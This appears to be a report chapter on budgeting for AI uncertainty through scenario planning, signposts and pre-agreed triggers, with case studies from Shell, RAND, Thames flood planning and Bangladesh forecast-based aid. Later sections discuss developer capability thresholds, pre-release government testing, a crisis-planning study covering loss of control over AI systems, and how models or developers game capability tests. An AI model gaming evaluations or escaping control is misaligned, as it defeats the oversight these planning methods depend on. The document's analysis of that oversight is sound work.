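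Suppose a company funds ten AI projects in stages. Each costs $1 million over a year, and five will fail. If the company reviews them after the first quarter and stops exactly those five, it saves $3.75 million. If it also stops one good project by mistake, it comes out ahead only if that project would have returned less than $4.5 million. Staging therefore works best where early results are informative and no single project is worth a great deal. It works badly for projects like cleaning up old customer records, which may show no results for 18 months and then make every later AI project easier.

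Companies can deal with this by reviewing different kinds of spending at different intervals, as the formula for the best review interval suggests. A monthly or quarterly review suits token bills, but data work, staff training and research need commitments of a year or more that the quarterly committee cannot reopen. The finance team should set that money aside before the token bill arrives, because otherwise it will be the first money used to cover an overrun on coding tools.

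## Scenario planning and signposts

A rolling forecast gives a finance team one updated estimate of the year ahead, while scenario planning gives managers several internally consistent accounts of the future so that they can work out in advance what they would do in each. For example, a company that has already thought through a doubling of AI prices knows which uses it would cut first. Scenario planning does not free up money, but it can help an organisation notice a change and agree on a response sooner.

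### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

The best-known case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, described its beginnings in *Scenarios* (1985). Shell had been planning six years ahead from forecasts, with a system that suited steady growth. Two longer-range studies cast doubt on the forecasts. They found that demand for oil would catch up with supply and that Gulf producers would then limit their output, shifting control of the market from buyers to sellers.

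In 1971 Wack's team combined obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and producers' taxes, into four futures. Senior managers found nothing they could act on in them. The team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. No major exporter had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income, so the countries with the most oil had good reason to leave some of it in the ground. Wack called this outcome "predetermined", like a flood downstream after heavy rain has fallen in the mountains.

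In September 1972 the team showed top managers two groups of scenarios. In one group, an oil shortage arrived in 1975, when a price agreement with producers was due for renegotiation. In the other, supply stayed ample, and the team used these scenarios to show how much Shell's existing plans took for granted. One of them, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

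The presentation persuaded top managers to adopt the method more widely, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. The team therefore rewrote the scenarios for 1973 around managers' own concerns, warning refiners, for instance, that their industry was about to become slow-growing. It also added "phantom" scenarios, in which the shortage came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices soon quadrupled.

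The oil shock shows that studying the interests of the main players can reveal a change that trend forecasts miss. It is weaker evidence that scenarios made the difference. Shell's earlier studies had already found the coming sellers' market, and the scenarios placed the shortage about two years later than it came. By Wack's account, the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Wack also had a stake in the story, and nobody compared Shell with a similar company that had the same studies but no scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's method was never really about prediction. If so, a fairer test is how many managers changed their plans before the shock, and at most a third did after the 1972 presentation.

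### Tying scenarios to decisions

Shell's planners wrote their scenarios first and then looked for decisions that the scenarios might affect. Assumption-Based Planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, starts from a plan that already exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. List the assumptions whose failure would force a major change to the plan.
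2. Pick out those that could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or more likely to fail if that would be better.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions in the first step "load-bearing" and illustrates the method with a dinner date. Booking a table on the restaurant's patio is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case your own breaks down is a hedge.

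Shell used scenarios and signposts when it was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, and listed people whose rise would be a sign of it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. To hedge, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. RAND took this account from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team, so it also comes from an insider.

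Hedges cost money, and RAND offered a test for which ones to fund immediately. An action can wait if a warning will come before the assumption fails and early enough to complete the action. If no warning is likely, the action can still wait if the organisation could complete it quickly after the failure. Otherwise the organisation should consider acting now.

This test is hard for organisations with long lead times. RAND noted that Army planning could not change the next two years' budget, so a signpost that appears less than two years ahead is too late for the regular budget. At METR's latest estimate of the pace of AI progress, the signpost would have to appear when AI could handle only tasks about a hundredth as long as those that would upset the plan. Few officials would act on such an early sign, so it is usually safer for them to fund a hedge now.

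### Waiting for the water to rise

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) extended this kind of planning to sequences of decisions, using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as its example. For each measure, such as raising a dyke, planners work out the conditions in which it would no longer be effective. They draw the options like a metro map, where each line is a measure that runs until those conditions arrive and each station is a point where they can switch to another measure. The finished plan lists the actions to take now, the options to keep open and the signs that would trigger the next action.

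London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works in much the same way. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, protects the city from high tides. It could last for decades if the sea rises slowly, but a faster rise might force the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, to rebuild it or put a new one further downstream. When the agency adopted the plan in 2012, it put off choosing between these options and set out to protect land that a future barrier might need, monitor sea levels and other indicators, and review the plan regularly. The 2023 update set 2040 as the date for choosing and brought forward the raising of some riverside defences from 2065 to 2050.

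An agency planning flood defences can put off choosing between them fairly safely because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year. It may need decades to build a barrier, but it also gets decades of warning. An AI signpost may give a few months' warning, so waiting for one makes sense only if the organisation can respond within that time.

### A customer-service plan, step by step

Suppose a company pays an outside call centre $6 million a year and is about to sign a contract for 2027 to 2029. AI already answers its customers' simple questions, but people handle full cases. When a refund is disputed, for instance, someone reads the account, checks the rules, decides, pays the customer and explains the result.

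| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Load-bearing assumption | AI cannot complete full cases unaided before 2030 |
| How it could fail | A new model manages long cases reliably, or a supplier sells a finished service that does |
| Signpost | The share of 300 closed cases that the newest models resolve correctly in a monthly trial, on a copy of the company's systems |
| Shaping action | Write down the refund rules that staff apply from memory, so that AI can follow them |
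| Hedge bought now | A one-year contract, renewable twice, at a 10% higher price |
| Decision held back | How many call-centre staff to pay for in 2028 |

The signpost uses the company's own cases instead of a benchmark. The shaping action makes the assumption fail sooner, since the company would gain from cheaper service.

If the assumption holds for all three years, the renewable contract costs $19.8 million instead of $18 million, so the hedge adds $1.8 million. If instead AI can take over half the work from January 2028 for $1 million a year, the company pays $6.6 million in 2027 and $4.3 million in each later year. The total is $15.2 million, a saving of $2.8 million. If these are the only two possibilities, the hedge is worth buying when the chance of the assumption failing exceeds 1.8/(1.8 + 2.8), or about 39%. If AI is not ready until January 2029, the saving falls to $0.5 million.

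The company must also check that the signpost will give enough warning. Suppose it needs four months to connect and test an AI system, and only then gives the call centre three months' notice. It would have to start by 1 June 2027 to save money from January 2028. A monthly trial gives good warning if the share of solved cases rises gradually, but almost none if one new model raises it from 10% to 80%. The company should therefore connect and test an existing model now, even if that model fails most cases. It can then wait until the end of September to decide.

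RAND recommends writing a scenario in which the assumption has already failed, because people notice needs in a vivid account that they miss in a list. In this scenario, half the call centre's desks are empty, and the remaining staff spend all day with angry customers whose cases the AI got wrong. That work is harder than the old job, so the company would need to keep its most experienced people, and the contract should let it choose who stays.

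### Tests of the method

Until recently, most evidence on scenario planning came from its users' own accounts. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of apparent success stories that are very weak as science, because they show neither the method's limits nor how it works. Early experiments used students and gave conflicting results. Business students in a 1993 study became less certain of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates in a 1996 study became more certain.

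For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three one-day workshops on American transport investments with a 30-year planning horizon. Transport executives, planners and other invited experts gave their opinions online a few days beforehand. Each then studied one scenario in a group, judged the investments against it and gave an opinion again. In the afternoon the groups compared all the scenarios, and everyone gave their opinions a third time.

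| Workshop host | Judgements compared | Result after seeing several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343, on 16 investments | 55% changed, but overall confidence stayed about the same |
| Ocean port | 285, on 15 investments | 69% changed; average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after |
| Federal transport agency | 351, on funding 13 kinds of infrastructure | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

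In the first two workshops, a judgement counted as changed if the expert altered either the advice or their confidence in it. Some of those changes may mean little, because the workshops had no control group and people often answer the same question slightly differently a few days later. The shift towards flexible options is less likely to be noise, since it went in one direction. But the questionnaire showed which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. The experts also did not have to bear the consequences of their recommendations. Even after the shift, half of their choices were for the least flexible option.

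More worryingly, seeing a single scenario tended to shift experts' judgements towards investments that suited it. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% for all investments. Whoever writes the scenarios can therefore influence which projects get money, which is a good reason to show decision-makers several. Experts were least likely to change the judgements they had been surest of, revising only about 36% of them.

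In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) studied a laboratory business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who first imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it. But the study found a similar limit, as the exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. Many departments with an established budget have also done very well with their existing strategy.

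A 2026 review by Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, treats the method's advantages as proven but accepts that there are no standard criteria for judging a scenario's quality. The six authors, including Phadnis, have built much of their careers on scenario planning. The experiments support only the more modest conclusion that scenarios can make people more willing to change course and to pay for flexibility. They do not show that organisations using scenarios get better results.

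### Preparing for many futures at once

In capability-based planning, a method from defence, planners work out what an organisation would need to be able to do across many different futures and then build those capacities, without ranking the futures by likelihood. The US government used 15 scenarios in this way to list what its emergency services needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

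In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the approach to governments facing AI crises. They argue that ranking risks by likelihood works badly for AI, citing Britain before COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

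The researchers chose four types of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each type they picked three features with two possible values, such as whether anybody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. They looked for scenarios that covered the eight possible combinations, whether likely or not. They then listed 65 capacities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment" for the ability to contain an AI system already in use.

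For every capacity and scenario, the researchers asked whether the capacity would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can use the resulting grid to choose capacities by its own criteria. It might favour those that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm, or only those that can stop a crisis.

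In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of the 65 capacities. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. In a biological or cyber crisis, by contrast, existing institutions could handle parts of the response. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when the team counted only capacities that could change the outcome decisively, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%.

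The researchers also found that Britain's risk register lists AI as a long-running problem instead of a possible sudden crisis, and that no named body is responsible for working out what all departments would need. They suggest choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would cost little.

They present these results as illustrations, and the small sample justifies that. The method is also of limited use for writing a budget because it ranks capacities without showing how much to spend on each. Another weakness is that it counts every scenario equally, which gives the most influence to the type of crisis with the most scenarios, as happened with terrorism in the American list. The researchers deliberately set no triggers for when to invest, so a government would still need signposts for capacities that are too expensive to keep ready all the time.

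Cheap, general capacities are useful in many scenarios. A company that can test a new model on its own cases within a week benefits whether AI improves quickly, a supplier disappears or prices jump. The monthly trial in the customer-service example is already such a capacity, and the company can justify it without a forecast for 2029.

### Scenarios that never reach the budget

Critics object that scenario exercises produce interesting discussions but leave the budget unchanged. Graham Molitor could not recall one worth the effort in some 50 years of forecasting (Molitor, *Scenarios*, 2009). The business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies find it hard to turn their scenarios into decisions. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, whose regulators and investors increasingly expect such work. Most of the companies gave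 little detail on how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment or risk management.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and attributes the failure to inertia. Managers who face a painful choice may defend a failing strategy, delay, or pass the decision to someone else. Interviews before the workshop can show whether they are likely to do this, and if they are, the organisation should probably spend its money on something else.

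Starting from a plan's assumptions partly solves the problem, because each step produces something a finance office can record. The customer-service company has a hedge with a price, a decision with a date and a trial that takes a few days of staff time each month. But there is little evidence that organisations using this method move money sooner. RAND conceded that no short-term result could prove a planning method and suggested judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because Shell's managers also appreciated the 1972 scenarios, but most then ignored them.

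### Futures too close to the present

Planners also tend to write scenarios that resemble the present. Dewar describes American officers in 1940 dismissing the idea that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii. In 2005 a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in which private companies had a larger role in human spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought this unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, in which the centre kept its traditional dominance. The team's work still had some influence, and the centre later formed more partnerships with industry.

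Making scenarios stranger does not solve this on its own. Wack found that managers reject a set of scenarios if none looks familiar, so he always included one in which nothing surprising happened, although such futures rarely come true. AI makes it harder to balance familiar scenarios with surprising ones. In March 2026, a scenario in which AI mastered ARC-AGI-3 by November would have looked extreme.

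Planners can imagine futures less like the present by declaring an assumption false and explaining how that happened. RAND also asked 16 Army and RAND experts to imagine waking after 30 years with no news except that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before describing the Army's new role. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed which changes mattered most to the plan. A company could ask its customer-service managers to imagine waking in December 2027 and choosing ten questions to ask about AI before setting the next budget. The questions that several managers choose are good candidates for signposts.

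## Designing triggers that release action early

A signpost shows that an assumption is failing, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. With a trigger, the organisation makes that decision in advance, during an ordinary planning round. It agrees on a condition and the action that will follow, and sets aside the money.

Reserving money and signing a contract to draw on when needed can remove most of the response lag. The company in the earlier example took 16 months on average to respond to a capability shift under a yearly budget. With both measures in place, it would take four months, one to notice the shift and three for training.

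### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The table shows them in a United Nations plan for floods in Bangladesh, set out in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), and in an invented plan for a government department that expects AI to get better at attacking its software.

| Part | Bangladesh floods, 2020 | Department's software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecasts for the Jamuna river at one gauging station | Number of 40 known flaws that a new model can exploit on an isolated copy of the department's systems |
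| Threshold | Readiness: more than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, of flow above 100,000 cubic metres a second. Action: forecast level, five days ahead, 0.85 metres above the official danger level | Readiness: 10 flaws. Action: 20 flaws |
| Judge | A forecast team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent | A security team from another department |
| Authority to act | The UN's emergency fund, using letters approved in advance | The head of security, without further approval |
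| Action | Cash, animal feed, storage drums, health and hygiene kits | Three months of extra repair staff |
| Money | $5.34 million for three UN agencies | $250,000 from a reserve in the yearly budget |
| Expiry or review | 31 October 2020, with one guaranteed payout | End of the fiscal year, with a new test each quarter |

If a trigger lacks one part, the others can be useless. Naming someone with authority to act would have helped the federal departments that lacked permission to use Claude Mythos Preview more than a better indicator would have.

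Expiry dates matter more for AI triggers than for flood triggers, because a river's danger level changes slowly, while a test that every model fails in January may be easy for all of them by December. Once that happens, a trigger based on the test no longer separates an unusual model from an ordinary one.

### Paying before the flood

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund usually pays for relief after a disaster. In 2020 it tried paying for flood relief in Bangladesh based on a forecast. Floods cover about a quarter of the country in an average year, so the plan applied only to floods of a size that occurs about once in five years.

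The plan used the ten-day forecast to release money for preparations, such as checking that families' mobile payment accounts worked. The five-day forecast then allowed agencies to hand out the aid, mainly a single payment of about $53 to each of some 60,000 poor households.

The head of the fund approved the plan on 26 June 2020. On 4 July the ten-day forecast gave a better than even chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July, and the fund released $5.2 million, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. Within four hours the agencies had authority to spend the money, which the United Nations called the fastest allocation in the fund's history. The government's five-day forecast confirmed the danger less than a week later. Agencies then helped about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.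 They eventually reached 321,715 people directly, against a planned 390,000, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

Each agency had submitted its project and budget before the forecast, and nobody could change them once it arrived. Bank transfers would still have taken too long, so the agencies agreed to spend their own money first and recover it from the fund. In a later flood in Nepal, the fund released $3.4 million within six minutes of the trigger, according to ReliefWeb.

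The aid seems to have worked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than comparable households that did not receive it. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may have other causes.

The planners also allowed for mistakes. In the historical record, both alarms occurred in about 40% of cases, only the ten-day alarm in another 30%, and only the five-day alarm in the rest. About three in seven ten-day alarms would therefore not have been followed by a five-day alarm, so agencies had to keep spending low until the second alarm and return what was left if it never came. The World Bank's pandemic insurance avoided false alarms by paying only after people had died, which made its payments late.

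### When an alarm is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding how many false alarms to accept. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability that the event is coming. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain that acting pays when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

p × L > C, so p > C/L

Suppose the department in the table faces a real shift in attackers' abilities in 20% of quarters. Its test catches 80% of the real shifts and raises a false alarm in 10% of the quiet quarters. Over 100 quarters there are 20 real shifts, of which the test catches 16, and 80 quiet quarters, in which it raises 8 false alarms. Sixteen of the 24 alarms are real, so

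p = 16/24 = 67%

If extra repair staff cost $250,000 and prevent a loss of $1 million, C/L is 25%, and the department should act on every alarm. Over 100 quarters, it pays for 24 responses and misses four shifts, at a total cost of $10 million, or $100,000 a quarter. Never acting would cost $200,000 a quarter, always acting $250,000, and acting on a perfect forecast $50,000.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

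| Case | Chance that an alarm is real | C/L | Cost per quarter with the trigger | Cost per quarter if the department never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Noisier test: catches 60%, false alarms in 50% of quiet quarters | 23% | 25% | $210,000 | $200,000 |
| Costlier action: $750,000 | 67% | 75% | $220,000 | $200,000 |
| Rarer shifts: 2% of quarters | 14% | 25% | $32,500 | $20,000 |

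In the last three cases the trigger costs more than doing nothing. The case of rarer shifts is the easiest to overlook, because the test is as good as before. Most of its alarms are false because real shifts are so rare. A trigger for rare events can still be worth using if the loss is large enough. If each rare shift would cost $10 million, C/L falls to 2.5%, and acting makes sense even though six alarms in seven are false.

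Acting on a false alarm can also cost more than acting on a real one, since someone has to send the staff home and explain the expense. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, add a term, ΔC, for this. Their condition simplifies to

p × L > C + (1 − p) × ΔC

If ΔC is $150,000, acting on the original trigger still pays, because the expected benefit of $667,000 exceeds the expected cost of $300,000. But if the test raised false alarms in 40% of quiet quarters, p would be 33%, and the expected benefit of $333,000 would be less than the expected cost of $350,000. Acting would then lose money, even though it passes the simple rule, which leaves out ΔC.

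These calculations depend on how good the indicator is. Flood planners can check a threshold against years of river records, but a department with five years of AI data might have seen only four real shifts. An indicator that catches half of all shifts has a 31% chance of catching at least three of those four, so the department could easily mistake it for one that catches 80%. The first version of an AI trigger should therefore start only cheap actions, and the department should record every alarm and miss so it can correct the threshold later.

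### What an AI trigger can measure

| Evidence | Possible indicator | When it arrives | Main weakness | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Results on the organisation's own cases | Within weeks of a release, or before it | Developers can train models for public tests | Security repairs, trials of new tools |
| Incidents | A confirmed attack that relied on AI | After the first victim | Many victims stay silent | Emergency repairs |
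| Prices | Cost of completing a fixed task | The same day | Shows nothing about safety | Renegotiating contracts |
| Adoption | Share of staff or rivals using a tool | Months later | Counts useless use too | Training, licences |
| Labour data | Vacancies or wages in one occupation | Months or years later | Many other causes | Retraining, income support |

CISA's directive BOD 26-04 already works partly on incidents, because a flaw's repair deadline gets shorter once attackers start using it.

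*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, argues that the evidence needed to trigger a policy should depend on the policy. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Labour policy can wait for observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity, because forecasts of those effects are unreliable and the damage usually takes longer to arrive. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

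The argument about labour assumes that disruption will be gradual, as the researchers acknowledge. If AI replaced many office workers within a year, unemployment figures would confirm it too late for governments to build retraining schemes or pass new benefit laws. A government can deal with this by writing the law and preparing the payment system now, so that only the payments depend on the data.

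Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a threshold means once a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The researchers therefore want triggers to start a reassessment instead. This is sensible for a new law or a large programme, but too cautious for the department's extra repair staff, who cost little and can leave after three months. The Bangladesh fund also showed that automatic payment works when the action is modest and everyone has already agreed on it.

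One of the report's own examples is the point at which AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. If "several weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, that point is about 1.6 doublings beyond the 27-hour time horizon METR reported in November 2026. At the recent pace, models would reach it around mid-2027, before the next federal fiscal year begins. The date is only a rough guide because METR's measurements have limits, but a department that wants to respond at that point would need to have the money in its budget already.

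### Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI developers have used triggers of this type since 2023, when Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky saw this as a way for people to agree on a plan even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

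Several governments have since built on the idea. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the rules:

- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define levels of risk by what models can do. At least one level must lie beyond current models, and developers estimate when they will reach it.
- California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
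- New York's law, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a 72-hour limit for reporting.
- A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, much like the two steps in Bangladesh. Crossing a red line can stop a model's release or further development.

These rules mostly let developers choose their own thresholds and responses, so a company can weaken its commitments and still comply with the law, provided it publishes the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

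Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little if others reach the same capability months later. Crossing the threshold can still lead the company to add safeguards and publish its assessment, but it no longer means that training will stop.

The tests may also fail to give early warning. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. Testing each new model can show that it has crossed a threshold, but gives little warning if one release is well below the threshold and the next is well above it.

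A health ministry or a hospital can still use a developer's announcement as one of its indicators. If the developer announced that a model had crossed the higher threshold, the ministry could start a review of vaccine stocks within a week. Because it would be relying on the company's judgement, the ministry should also have its own scientists or a national testing institute look at the evidence.

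### Seeing a model before its release

Governments can notice a shift sooner if they test models before the public gets them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If government testers work as fast as METR, they could finish an evaluation before release.

Noticing a change one month earlier shortens the company's 16-month lag by only 6%. With a trigger in place, the lag is four months, and the same month shortens it by a quarter. Early access is therefore much more useful to an organisation that has already decided how to respond. The results also have to reach the people who need them, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information.

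The government can also use what it learns to hold a model back. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Limiting a release gives the government time to prepare, but it also gives developers a reason to share less. Early access doesn't cover models from companies that stay out of the framework.

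### Disputed evidence and moving thresholds

Another of RAND's examples would prompt a reassessment when AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for Anthropic that fall on opposite sides of that threshold. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but it completed only 26% of the company's research and development work in August with no more than high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Officials who had agreed on "50% automated" without choosing a measure could argue for months about whether the threshold had been met.

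Defining the trigger precisely solves part of this problem, and choosing a judge who gains nothing from the answer solves more of it. In Bangladesh, the Red Crescent led the team that monitored the forecasts and also received some of the money. This conflict of interest mattered little because others produced the forecasts and the thresholds were numerical. AI evaluations leave more room for interpretation, so the judge's independence matters more.

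Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want companies to report standard figures on how far AI has automated their research. They also suggest that governments could require outside evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does with inspectors at power plants. Outside evaluators and auditors depend on companies for access, and few people have the necessary skills. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

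An organisation is most tempted to move a threshold just before crossing it, because the agreed action then starts to look burdensome. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Some changes are justified, since early thresholds are often badly chosen. A reasonable rule would let the organisation tighten a threshold at once but loosen it only after a fixed delay, such as six months, with published reasons and the outside judge's agreement.

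### Gaming and alarm fatigue

People who know the threshold may try to push the result above or below it. A supplier that wants a contract has a reason to train its model for the test, and a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. The department in the example can protect itself by keeping its 40 flaws secret and replacing some each quarter.

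A second indicator also makes gaming harder. Suppose the department adds another test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of it. When both tests raise an alarm, the chance of a real shift is 94%, enough to justify the $750,000 action that a single alarm could not. The cost per quarter then falls to $174,000, against $200,000 for never acting. When at least one test raises an alarm, the chance is 56%, enough to justify the $250,000 action. In practice two AI tests will share some errors, so the real gain is smaller, and it is better to pair a benchmark with an incident report or a price change than with a second benchmark.

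Repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond, even when the figures justified each response. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe a British warning system for surface flooding in which only 9 of 36 advisories preceded a flood. At that rate, any three consecutive advisories have a 42% chance of all being false alarms. Emergency workers said that if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct, they could do little beyond raising awareness. Although 86% of those who received the warnings found them useful, only 59% said they had acted on them. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* proposes a method that counts this loss of trust as a cost of the forecast.

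Graded responses also help. The British system had three levels of alert, for a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of extreme rain, and planners can match each level to an action. A weak AI signal might lead the department to check that its contractors are available, and a stronger one to bring them in. Staff then get used to alarms that require little work, and a false one is easier to forgive. Publishing the expected number of false alarms at the start also helps, because a manager who has said to expect a third of alarms to be false can defend the first one.

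### When several parties must act together

A department can set its own threshold wherever it likes, but competing companies or countries that want to stop short of a danger have a harder problem because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everybody lost €15. The players announced their intended contributions before making their real choices.

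When players knew that their group had to contribute 150 chips to avoid a loss, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, including groups that did not know exactly how large the loss would be. When they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Most players contributed less than they had pledged.

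The arithmetic explains why. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of W chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/W, so buying it is worth the money only if

15/W > 0.95, so W < 15.8

With a range of 100 chips, the extra chip saves the buyer only €0.15 on average. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a known threshold, eight groups in ten avoided the loss. With a range of 10 chips, four in ten were certain to avoid it and the others still had some chance of doing so. With a range of 20 or more, no group avoided it.

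Better evidence might arrive partway through, as it could with AI. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played a ten-round game in which they had to contribute enough to reach an uncertain threshold and avoid a loss. Some groups received a warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning that placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value clearly raised contributions. If the threshold had been at that expected value, 70% of these groups would have avoided the loss, compared with 30% of groups that received no warning, though with ten groups of each type that difference could be chance. A warning accurate only to within 30% made little difference.

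AI evidence is far less precise. METR's estimates have much wider error ranges, and nobody knows which time horizon, if any, marks the start of serious danger. The experiments suggest that fear of an uncertain threshold will not be enough to make rival developers stop together. But they used students playing for small sums, who had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge, so the results probably understate what governments could achieve.

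Negotiators can agree on a visible threshold, such as a score on a shared evaluation, and a penalty for crossing it. The threshold may be in the wrong place, but each party knows where it is and what the penalty is. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that did not join. An AI agreement would also need a way to check who had crossed the threshold, and Chan and colleagues want governments to start preparing tools for this before they have an agreement to enforce.
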